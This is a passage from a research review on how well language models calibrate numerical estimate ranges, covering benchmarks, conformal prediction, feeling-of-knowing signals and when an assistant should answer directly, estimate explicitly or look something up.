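Some of the misses in FermiEval may be due to errors in the answer key. One of its four sample questions is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 13, meaning 10¹³. Pennsylvania has an area of about 1.19 × 10¹¹ square metres, and a penny, which is 1.905 centimetres across, takes up about 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ square metres in a square grid. Covering the state would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies, roughly 30 times the key's answer. A model that correctly gave a range of 14 to 15 would have been marked wrong.

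Two of the other sample answers are the right order of magnitude. The key gives about 10⁶ feet for the wrapping needed to label enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool, and a calculation gives 2 million. For the force of a tennis serve, the key gives about 10³ newtons, and a calculation assuming a contact time of 5 milliseconds gives roughly 600. Four questions are too few to estimate how common mistakes are in the rest of the key. But mistakes alone could explain the result at the 99% level only if about a third of the answers were wrong, and models also give ranges that are too narrow on questions whose answers come from data.

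### Survey statistics

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. They took the correct answers from four datasets on personality, American health, health around the world and jobs. Like Renda and colleagues, they calculated most of the statistics themselves from raw data.

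The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%, largely because Haiku's typical error was about 90% of the true value, compared with 23% for Opus.

Some questions were vague. One was about the share of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" but didn't define "extremely high". That makes a precise estimate difficult, but a model that detected the ambiguity should have given a wider range.

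On the American health questions, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. They did well on rare conditions but badly on common ones. An error like this could affect every method of estimating, because a model that underestimates how common illness is will tend to underestimate each factor that depends on it.

Hobor and colleagues set most of the models to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Across all the models that reason, higher effort made the ranges significantly wider relative to the estimates but didn't significantly change how often they contained the truth. It made some models more accurate. For example, GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% to 39% when effort rose from low to medium. Comparisons between settings are sometimes misleading because models refused or failed to answer some questions. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid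 answer to 89% of the questions because it reached its output limit before replying.

The researchers also ran a small test with web search on 25 questions from each dataset. Search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search interferes with what a model has already learned. Another possibility is that the exact statistic isn't online, so the search returns a figure for a different year or group and the model relies on it too much.

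### Forecasts

Models do better on forecasts, though their ranges are still too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply. All the models had been trained on earlier data and could search about 320,000 older news articles.

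Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the target, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the outcome. The figure was 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

Models' ranges contained the true value much less often when the quantity was large. For values between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. For values above 100,000, most did so less than 65% of the time, and several less than half the time.

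Unlike Hobor and colleagues, Qin and Andriushchenko found that more reasoning usually helped. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, and its interval score also improved, so the gain didn't come only from making every range wider. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro improved by two or three percentage points, and GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Each question in this comparison came with background information, which may have given the models more to reason about. Searching the news archive also tended to help, especially for the weaker models, probably because it contained recent facts relevant to the question.

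GPT-5.4's ranges contained the outcome 68% of the time when it was asked for a range without a confidence level, and 75% of the time when it was asked for a 90% range. Specifying 90% also improved the interval score by about a third. An assistant that volunteers a "plausible range" is therefore likely to make it narrower than one aiming for a specific percentage.

### The newest models

The most recent results come from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which used a different kind of task. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read stories with tables of artificial data and had to estimate how strongly one thing affects another. The models could write and run code. The researchers knew the exact answers because they had generated the data.

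Across all the effects, the 95% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-6 Astra's ranges. The overall figure was 79% with clean data, but only 29% when the tables contained only very noisy measurements of the important variables.

In nearly all their failed analyses, the leading models used standard statistical methods to calculate the range. These methods usually measure how much an estimate would change with a different sample of data. They don't automatically account for a wrong model of the measurement noise, just as the ranges of the factors don't account for a wrong decomposition. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 estimated an effect of −0.017, with a range from −0.048 to 0.013, but the true effect was −0.121. All eight leading models missed it in all three attempts.

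Leban and colleagues classed 72% of the misses as well centred but too narrow, and calculated that the typical range of this kind would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. This classification may be too generous to the models, because it divides each error by one plus the size of the true effect. It therefore counts Fable's estimate of −0.017 as close to the true −0.121, although the estimate is about a seventh of the true size. The models were also analysing data, not making rough estimates from memory. The results do show that strong technical skills haven't made the newest models' ranges reliable.

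### What the width of a range does tell a user

Even ranges that are too narrow can help a user judge which answers to trust. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, collected 960 answers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to five Fermi problems and three financial questions. Wider ranges tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.57 (1 would mean that the two always rose together). Qin and Andriushchenko saw the same tendency in all of their models. A user can therefore treat an unusually wide range as a warning that the estimate may be far off, though a narrow range doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

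But models adjust too little to difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) fixed the width of the range and asked for the confidence instead. Eleven models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, then stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could check each stated chance.

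The models stated an average confidence of 34.2% that their guesses were within one year of the right answer, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easier versions of the question they tended to be underconfident. Across all versions, the five reasoning models were well calibrated on average, stating 53.5% when the true figure was 54.2%. The six models without reasoning were overconfident, stating 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%. This is a favourable case, because human lifespans are among the best-documented quantities.

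A wide range doesn't help if its centre is far from the truth. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict how well various algorithms would perform. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true ones, but the median model was right only 13.9% of the time. Ranges chosen at random were right 36.5% of the time, and only one model did better.

### Using past errors to widen a range

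Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on old questions to correct its ranges on new ones. It doesn't require the model to be well calibrated or its errors to follow a bell curve. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the general procedure. The following example, with invented results, shows how it could work for 90% ranges on Fermi questions.

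1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. Suppose there are 19.
2. Ask the model for a 90% range on each, and convert the limits and the true answers to logarithms.
3. Measure how far each true answer lies beyond the nearer limit. If it lies inside the range, count the distance as negative.
4. Sort the 19 distances from smallest to largest and take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 20, so the 18th. Suppose it is 0.8.
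5. On each new question, move both limits outwards by 0.8 on the log scale, which is a factor of 6.3.

If the model then gives a range of 50,000 to 200,000 for a new question, the corrected range is about 7,900 to 1.26 million. If the 18th distance had been negative, the procedure would have narrowed the range.

If the new question is the same kind as the 19 old ones, the corrected range has at least a 90% chance of containing the truth. When all 20 distances are ranked from smallest to largest, the new question's distance is equally likely to fall in any position. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th-smallest old distance, and whenever it is, the corrected range contains the truth.

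By the same argument, the method needs at least 19 questions for a 95% range and at least 99 for a 99% range. With fewer, the rule would require a distance beyond the largest on the list.

In FermiEval, this method brought every main model's coverage close to the target. At the 99% level it also cut the average interval score from 293 to 119, so the wider ranges were better overall.

Hobor and colleagues used a version that multiplies the width of each range instead of adding a fixed amount. They divided each old error by the width of the model's range, sorted the results, and took the appropriate value, q, from the list. The new range was the estimate plus or minus q times the original width. This brought most groups of questions close to the 95% target.

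Hobor and colleagues report that q was usually between 2 and 5 and conclude that the ranges had to become 2 to 5 times as wide. But their formula extends the range by q times the original width on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide. For example, if a model estimates 20% with a range of 18% to 22%, the width is 4 points, so q = 2 gives 12% to 28% and q = 5 gives 0% to 40%. They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each group, but a 95% guarantee needs 19.

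The guarantee holds on average over all questions. A method could be right on every easy question and only half of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. If the model's own widths are only weakly related to how hard the questions are, the corrected ranges will be too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones.

### When new questions differ from old ones

The argument about order fails if the new question isn't like the calibration questions. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to unfamiliar questions, where an assistant most needs a reliable range.

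*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measures the effect on world models, which predict the results of actions. The researchers calibrated 95% ranges on 500 cases, then tested them on increasingly different cases. They also tried to correct for the differences by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resembled the new ones. The weights in this table are based on exact knowledge of how the cases had changed.

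| Strength of the change | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, weighted method | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 95.4% | 367 |
| 1 | 81.3% | 96.3% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 70.9% | 96.1% | 73 |

Weighting restored the coverage, but at the strongest change the 500 weighted cases gave only as much information as about 73 unweighted ones. At that level, weights estimated from the data worked about as well as exact ones, but coverage fell to 92.5% when the researchers capped the largest weights.

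*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a limit on how much coverage can be lost. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), it is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ.

Each calibration question i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and w̃ᵢ is that weight divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the probabilities would change if question i and the new question swapped places. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and can't exceed 1.

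Suppose 20 of 100 calibration questions are exactly like the new one, with a distance of 0, and the other 80 have a distance of 0.5. With equal weights, the sum is 80 × 0.5/101, or about 0.40, so the guarantee for a 90% range falls to 50%. If the 80 dissimilar questions get a weight of zero, the guarantee returns to 90% but is based on only 20 questions. In practice nobody knows the distances exactly, so someone has to judge which old questions resemble the new one.

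For language models, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes automating that judgement. The method turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to calibration questions with similar numbers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, it kept coverage closer to the target than the ordinary method did when the subject changed. But similar wording doesn't ensure similar errors. A question about dentists in Tashkent in 1931 can be worded much like one about dentists in Paris in 2019, but far better records exist for the Paris question.

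A change to the model can also break the guarantee, even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models in 12 configurations, varying settings such as temperature and the numerical precision of the parameters. They found that coverage measured with the same settings used for calibration can substantially overstate the coverage users get when the settings differ. A company that changes how it runs its assistant would therefore need to repeat the calibration.

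Calibration is also harder for sparse-data questions, because it requires known answers. Questions with answers in reference books are mostly about well-documented things, so a model's errors on them will tend to be smaller than its errors on sparse-data questions. New statistics, like those that Renda and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues calculated, are a better source, as are forecasts whose outcomes have since become known. No comparable set exists for lawsuits on Mars. A model can estimate the number by several methods and widen the range for errors the methods may share, but no past record can show how much to widen it.

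## Can a model tell that it lacks the knowledge to answer directly?

A model can partly tell, because its internal activity and the pattern of its answers contain incomplete information about whether a direct answer will be right. The confidence it states is often a poor guide, though. People face a similar problem, because they judge whether they know an answer largely by how familiar the question looks.

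### How people choose between recalling and calculating

Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for a person's judgement, before answering a question, of whether they can answer it. *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992) studied this judgement with unfamiliar arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some until people learned the answers. Each time a problem appeared, people had to say whether they would recall the answer or calculate it. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997), which extended the experiment, reports that people had 850 milliseconds to choose, too little time to recall the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to give a recalled answer or 20 seconds to give a calculated one.

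People usually chose well between recalling an answer and calculating it, but their choices depended more on how often they had seen the parts of a problem than on whether they knew its answer. When a familiar problem's multiplication sign was changed to a plus sign, or the reverse, people were just as likely to choose recall, although they had never learned the new answer.

They might have recalled the answer to the original problem and mistaken it for the answer to the new one. To test this, Schunn and colleagues showed 25 people some problems many times but let them answer only two times in seven. The other times, the screen went blank straight after people chose whether to recall the answer. People still chose recall according to how often they had seen the problem, even though they had few chances to learn the answer.

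Rewards affect the choice too. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the experiment and analysed the choices of 19 people. Their choices were much better than chance, but only 20% to 45% of attempts to recall the answer succeeded in time, depending on the stage of the experiment. A correct answer earned 50 points if recalled and 5 if calculated, so recall was worth trying whenever its chance of success exceeded about 10%.

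Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued that people have no internal directory of what their memory contains. They judge whether they know an answer by trying to recall it and going by how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. Someone asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain might think of Liechtenstein and feel as sure as someone who thinks of Andorra.

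Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) joined the two explanations in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*. In their account, familiarity acts first, and the amount that comes to mind matters later, if the question seems familiar enough to start a search. *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) reports two experiments in which making the cue words familiar raised people's feeling of knowing but didn't improve their recall.

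Such a judgement would go wrong on two of the earlier examples, because familiarity is a better test for strange wording than for missing data. The length of the Nile in glims may seem unanswerable because nobody has heard of a glim, but finding it takes one division. In the question about dentists in Tashkent in 1931, every word is familiar and plenty of facts about the Soviet Union may come to mind, but none of them is the number of dentists.

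### Four signals and what they cost

Language models that check their own work usually do so after writing an answer. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, propose a check before the model answers, based on theories of how people monitor their own memory. They didn't test the proposal, but other researchers have measured several signals that such a check could use.

| Signal | What it measures | Cost |
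|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model gives to its own answer, or to "yes" when asked whether it can answer | One run of the network for "yes"; an answer and another run to check a finished answer |
| Disagreement | How much repeated answers differ | Many answers, often 20 or more |
| Classifier on internal activations | How closely the network's internal state resembles its state on questions it got wrong | One run, plus labelled examples and access to the network |
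| Stated confidence | The rating the model writes when asked | One short reply |

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, compared all four on one task. They asked six models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to name the word for each of 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese. A model failed on a definition if all 21 of its attempts were wrong.

They scored each signal by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly above one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The first three signals scored between 0.52 and 0.84, with the classifier doing worse than both disagreement and the model's probability that its finished answer was true. Stated confidence was no better than random guessing. A prompt designed to make the models use the whole scale raised its score only to between 0.50 and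 0.59.

Token probabilities take little compute to obtain, but they can be high for a wrong answer. A model that has memorised the riddle about the cowboy may give a high probability to "Friday is a horse" in the altered version. The probability of an answer can also look too low because the model divides it among several wordings, such as "Britain" and "the UK".

Comparing repeated answers avoids the second problem if the researcher groups answers with the same meaning. The usual measure is entropy,

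H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. If 20 answers split evenly between two groups, H is 1. If they all agree, H is 0.

But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and checking for disagreement among its answers would then miss the error. When Xia and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the view that countries should manage their international relations without input from others, it answered "isolationism" all 21 times. The correct answer was "unilateralism".

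A classifier trained on a model's internal activations for right and wrong answers may learn which questions are hard in general, rather than anything specific to the model. In the Chinese half of the study, a simple formula based on four features of each item's difficulty beat every classifier. The average failure rate of the other five models beat every classifier in both languages. A classifier could still be useful in practice, but its success is weak evidence that the model has knowledge about itself.

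When a model is asked whether it knows something, its answer tends to reflect its reporting habits. In a wider test of 14 models on the 1,503 English definitions, the models could reply that the word was on the tip of their tongue. Gemma 3 27B gave this reply 4 times and Mistral 7B gave it 1,468 times, while the number of words the models could recognise but not produce varied much less. Stated confidence can still be useful, since the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were well calibrated on average about human lifespans, but its value seems to depend on the model and the subject.

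### Missing knowledge and failed recall

A wrong direct answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. Across all the English failures, models produced the right word in 61.6% of cases when given the first letter, compared with 11.2% when they tried again without it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found the same gap in stronger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking first they couldn't recall 25% to 33%. When models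 did think first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

These percentages are for facts that were very probably in the training data, so they would be lower for obscure statistics. They matter for the choice of method because written steps can help a model recall a figure it has stored, but not one it never learned. None of the signals Xia and colleagues tested could reliably separate words a model recognised but failed to produce from words it neither recognised nor produced.

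### Internal features for known and unknown names

Some models contain a mechanism that resembles a check for familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that distinguished known basketball players, films, cities and songs from unknown ones. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

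In all four categories, one feature was active mainly for known names and another mainly for unknown ones. The second responded to slightly altered names, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline to answer almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers had found the features in a version of Gemma without assistant training, so assistant training seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use.

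Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates a feature that switches this circuit off. With an unknown name such as Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and Claude declines to answer. When the researchers activated the known-name feature anyway, Claude consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

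The mechanism can also fail without interference. If Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the known-name feature may still switch off the default refusal, and Claude then makes up an answer. People made a similar mistake when a familiar pair of numbers appeared with a different sign.

For the same reason, these features may not help with sparse-data questions. Tashkent is a well-known city, so a known-name feature would probably be active whether or not the model had any figure for the number of dentists there. The proposed magazine has no name. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the mechanism may be specific to recalling facts about named things.

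### When a model learns new facts

Developers often train a finished model further to update its knowledge. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether its judgement of what it can answer keeps up. They use "feeling of knowing" only for this measurable judgement, without implying that the model has any experience. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and calculated

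J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

They then compared J with whether the model's answer was right.

To locate the judgement in the network, they disrupted the part of the question that named its subject. They then restored the original internal state one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the network had the strongest effect. Earlier research by others had found that models recall facts about one third of the way through.

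This order suggests that the judgement draws on the results of recall, as in Koriat's account. But the late signal also appeared when the answer or the judgement was wrong, so its location doesn't show that it tracks real knowledge. The location can also change with the prompt and the method of disruption.

The researchers taught seven models new facts by ordinary training, then trained them to judge whether they could answer, and tested them on questions outside the training set. The next table shows the results, with the AUC of J in the last three columns.

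| Model | Accuracy before and after new facts | Judgement before | After new facts | After judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
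| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Larger Qwen models were generally better at judging whether they knew an answer, while the two smallest were close to chance even before training. Training on new facts made all seven models more accurate but made six of them worse at this judgement. The 3-billion-parameter model lost nearly all of its ability, while the other five scores fell by only 0.016 to 0.042. But in a separate run, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.735 to 0.592, so the size of the decline appears to depend on the details of training.

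Training the judgement afterwards made it better than it was originally in all seven models. The training didn't work for every model family, though, and two Llama 2 models stayed at chance.

Fu and colleagues also designed a method to limit the damage in the first place and tested it on Qwen2.5 7B:

1. They took the model's own answers to 5,000 questions, corrected only the wrong part of each and trained on that part. They saved copies of the model as it learned.
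2. They trained a separate set of parameters to predict whether each saved copy could answer each question. The correct judgement for a question could therefore change from "no" to "yes" as the model learned.
3. They trained the model to reason briefly, judge whether it could answer, and then answer or explain why it couldn't. A correct answer to an answerable question earned 2 points and a good explanation of missing knowledge earned 0.5. Declining an answerable question cost 1 point, and attempting an unanswerable one and getting it wrong cost 2.

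On 1,000 new questions, the AUC rose from 0.688 in the original model to 0.809. Ordinary training on the same facts lowered it to 0.519 and weakened other signals, such as the answer's own probability, whose AUC fell from 0.730 to 0.541. An existing method that trains models to state their confidence had scored 0.810 on the original model, so the new method's advantage was that it kept the judgement up to date. Over three rounds of new facts, a judgement trained only in the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while one retrained each round stayed near 0.80.

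The repaired model was still too confident. It judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong, down from 68% in the original model. It also judged that it couldn't answer 18% of those it got right, up from 12%.

In another test, the researchers had the 7-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems and asked it at various points whether it could solve them correctly. J moved closer to 0 or 1 as the model wrote more of the solution. But the researchers checked how well J predicted the model's final "yes" or "no", not whether the solution was right. Writing out an explicit estimate might likewise make a model's judgement of that estimate more definite but no more accurate.

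### Surprise that doesn't become doubt

A model can respond internally to something unfamiliar and still write as if it were familiar. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, so that they could tell which questions were out-of-distribution. They gave it 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 real events with one invented detail. In one event of the third kind, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying.

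The model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts a text less well, averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for real events with an invented detail. The familiar parts of the real events seem to have led the model to predict something other than the invented detail.

The model's writing showed no matching increase in doubt. Phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" appeared in 3.5% of its answers to out-of-distribution questions and 8.3% of those to familiar ones. Officials in classical texts often humbly profess ignorance and then answer in detail, and the model had learned this habit. The difference is only suggestive, because it comes from seven stages of one training run.

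The researchers tested eight models, covering Classical Chinese, English and Japanese, and found higher surprise at invented events in all but the two smallest Japanese ones. No model's writing showed doubt that tracked this surprise. All eight are small and have no assistant training, so the study shows that learning to predict text doesn't teach models to express doubt, but leaves open how often a current assistant does so.

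Surprise, measured as perplexity, would also be hard to use as a warning that a model lacks knowledge. Ordinary classical prompts had an average perplexity of 229, well above that of the invented history, and English text reached 28,129. A fixed threshold would flag a question in a foreign language but miss the invented story of Su Shi's flying lesson, which has high perplexity only in comparison with a similar real event.

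### Judging whether a method fits the problem

An assistant that changes methods also has to judge whether the new method suits the question. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar judgement about arithmetic shortcuts, such as finding 98 × 34 by subtracting 2 × 34 from 100 × 34. The researchers paired problems that had a shortcut with similar ones that didn't, and asked five models whether a clever observation would make each problem much faster to solve.

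| Model | Correct when a shortcut existed | Correct when none did | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 0% | 65% |
| Qwen3 30B | 97% | 4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 21% | 61% |

GPT-4o mini answered yes every time and was right 66% of the time, because about two thirds of the problems had a shortcut. No other model scored higher. The test may be a little harsh, since it counts 47 × 40 as having no shortcut, though many people would multiply 47 by 4 and add a zero.

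A model that says a shortcut exists may not use it. On four-digit problems that had shortcuts, the models used them in 20% to 39% of their step-by-step answers, but in 68% to 86% when the prompt encouraged number sense and estimation. This prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points, while the accuracy of the two models with 8 billion parameters stayed the same or fell.

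Recognising a method afterwards was easier. GPT-4.1 mini correctly labelled 91% of finished solutions as shortcuts or ordinary calculations, and GPT-4o mini labelled 70% correctly. These are small or older models, and the researchers limited the length of their replies. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a model to judge whether an explicit estimate would help, because it may answer yes in almost every case.

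### From facts to estimates

Most of this evidence comes from questions that have one right answer, whereas an estimate can be wrong by 10% or by a factor of 1,000. A model that can't give the magazine's exact circulation may have good reason to put it in the tens of thousands. Asking whether the model can answer "correctly" therefore makes sense only with a stated tolerance, such as a factor of three.

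The spread of the answers' logarithms is also a more informative measure of disagreement than entropy. If ten answers all lie between 150,000 and 170,000 copies but no two are the same, their entropy is as high as if they were far apart. But a small spread is weak evidence of accuracy, because most of the error Fortuna and Bertalanič measured was item-level error, which repeating the question doesn't reveal.

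Token probabilities probably carry over better, since those that Epstein and colleagues recorded for GPT-4o mini gave wider ranges than the model wrote.

Results can fail to transfer even from one kind of recall to another. Xia and colleagues repeated their first-letter test on 300 items that weren't vocabulary questions, and the hint recovered 2% of the answers, compared with 63% for English words.

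A larger gap is that none of these studies tested whether a signal can identify the questions on which an explicit estimate beats a direct answer. All these signals concern whether the direct answer will be right, but an explicit estimate helps only if the assistant knows the parts better than the whole, so it would have to check the parts too. Suppose it is estimating the number of dentists in Tashkent. If its answers about the city's population agree closely but its answers about dentists per head vary by a factor of 50, splitting the question up may help little.

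### Warning signs

The evidence supports several warning signs, although their absence doesn't show that a direct answer is safe:

- A familiar form contains an altered condition, as in the changed riddles and the arithmetic problems with switched signs. If a model gives the same answer to the usual version and the altered one, it may have ignored the change.
- A well-known name appears with an obscure detail, such as a city with a count of one profession in one year. Recognising the name can set off an answer that the model has no facts to support.
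- Repeated or reworded questions produce estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.
- The model gives different supporting figures when asked for them separately, as Qwen3 32B did with the height of Mount Davis.
- The developer has recently trained the model on new facts and hasn't recalibrated the signal that is supposed to show what it knows.

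## What rule should decide between a direct answer, an explicit estimate and no answer?

An assistant should give the reply that will leave the user best off, after allowing for the time and computation it takes to produce. It has six main options and can use several in one reply.

| Option | When it suits | In the magazine example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | The fact appears often in the training data | The number of households in the country |
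| Look it up | A record exists and the assistant can reach it | The circulation of an aquarium magazine |
| Estimate explicitly | No record exists, but the model knows the parts better than the whole | The new magazine's yearly circulation |
| Combine two answers | Their errors are largely unrelated | The estimates based on owners and on the aquarium magazine |
| Ask the user | The user knows something that would change the answer | Whether "circulation" means copies of each issue or copies a year |
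| Decline | Any figure would mislead more than it helps | A guaranteed circulation for an advertising contract |

The assistant should usually look for a record first, because a good record is better than any estimate. The record has to match the question, though. In Hobor and colleagues' small test, web search made two of the three models less accurate. If nobody has recorded the total, the assistant can still look up some of the parts.

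### When is more calculation worth its cost?

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a calculation like any other action, with a benefit and a price. An assistant that follows this rule does more work only if

expected loss now − expected loss after the work > cost of the work.

"Loss" here means the harm a wrong answer does to the user. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths later applied the same idea to human thinking. In their account, people try to maximise expected benefit minus a penalty for the computation used (summarised in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026).

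A calculation has value for a decision only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the magazine's publisher would gain $200,000 if it succeeded and lose $300,000 if it failed, and the direct answer implies a 50% chance of success (all figures here are invented). Launching would lose $50,000 on average, so the publisher would drop the plan. Now suppose an explicit estimate would put the chance at either 80% or 20%, with both results equally likely. At 80%, launching would gain $100,000 on average. At 20%, the publisher would still drop the plan. Before anyone does the calculation, it is therefore worth half of $100,000, or $50,000, which is far more than the cost of a few seconds of computing.

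If failure would cost $2 million instead, launching would lose money on average even with an 80% chance of success. The calculation couldn't change the decision, so it would be worth nothing for this purpose.

Computing is often the smallest drawback of an explicit estimate. The user also has to wait and read, and may trust a worked answer more than it deserves. The expected reduction in loss is harder to judge, because the assistant has to predict it before doing the work. One approach is to measure how much explicit estimates have helped on similar questions with known answers. Judging each step alone can also lead the assistant to stop too early, since better figures for one factor may not change the decision even when better figures for three would.

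Hu and colleagues tested whether models change methods as a problem grows. In each puzzle, a model received records of several variables and an outcome, and had to find the two variables that determined the outcome. It could check each pair of variables against all the records, or go through the records and cross out the pairs each one ruled out. Across 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and moved towards crossing out when there were many. They moved less, or not at all, when each record ruled out fewer pairs.

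The researchers concluded that models weigh benefits against costs even without being explicitly rewarded for saving effort. The evidence is indirect because they inferred the costs rather than measuring them, and puzzle size only weakly predicted which method a model chose. Both methods involved explicit working, so the experiment doesn't show whether models start working explicitly when they should. It did show that explicit working helps. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer directly, its accuracy soon approached chance or zero as the puzzles grew, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, stayed almost perfect.

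### Replacing the direct answer or averaging it in

Once an assistant has made an explicit estimate, it has two answers and must decide how much weight each deserves. Suppose neither is systematically too high or too low. Let d be the standard deviation of the direct answer's log error, e that of the explicit estimate, and r the correlation between the two errors. If the direct answer gets weight w and the explicit estimate gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

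V = w²d² + (1 − w)²e² + 2w(1 − w)rde.

V is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = (e² − rde) / (d² + e² − 2rde).

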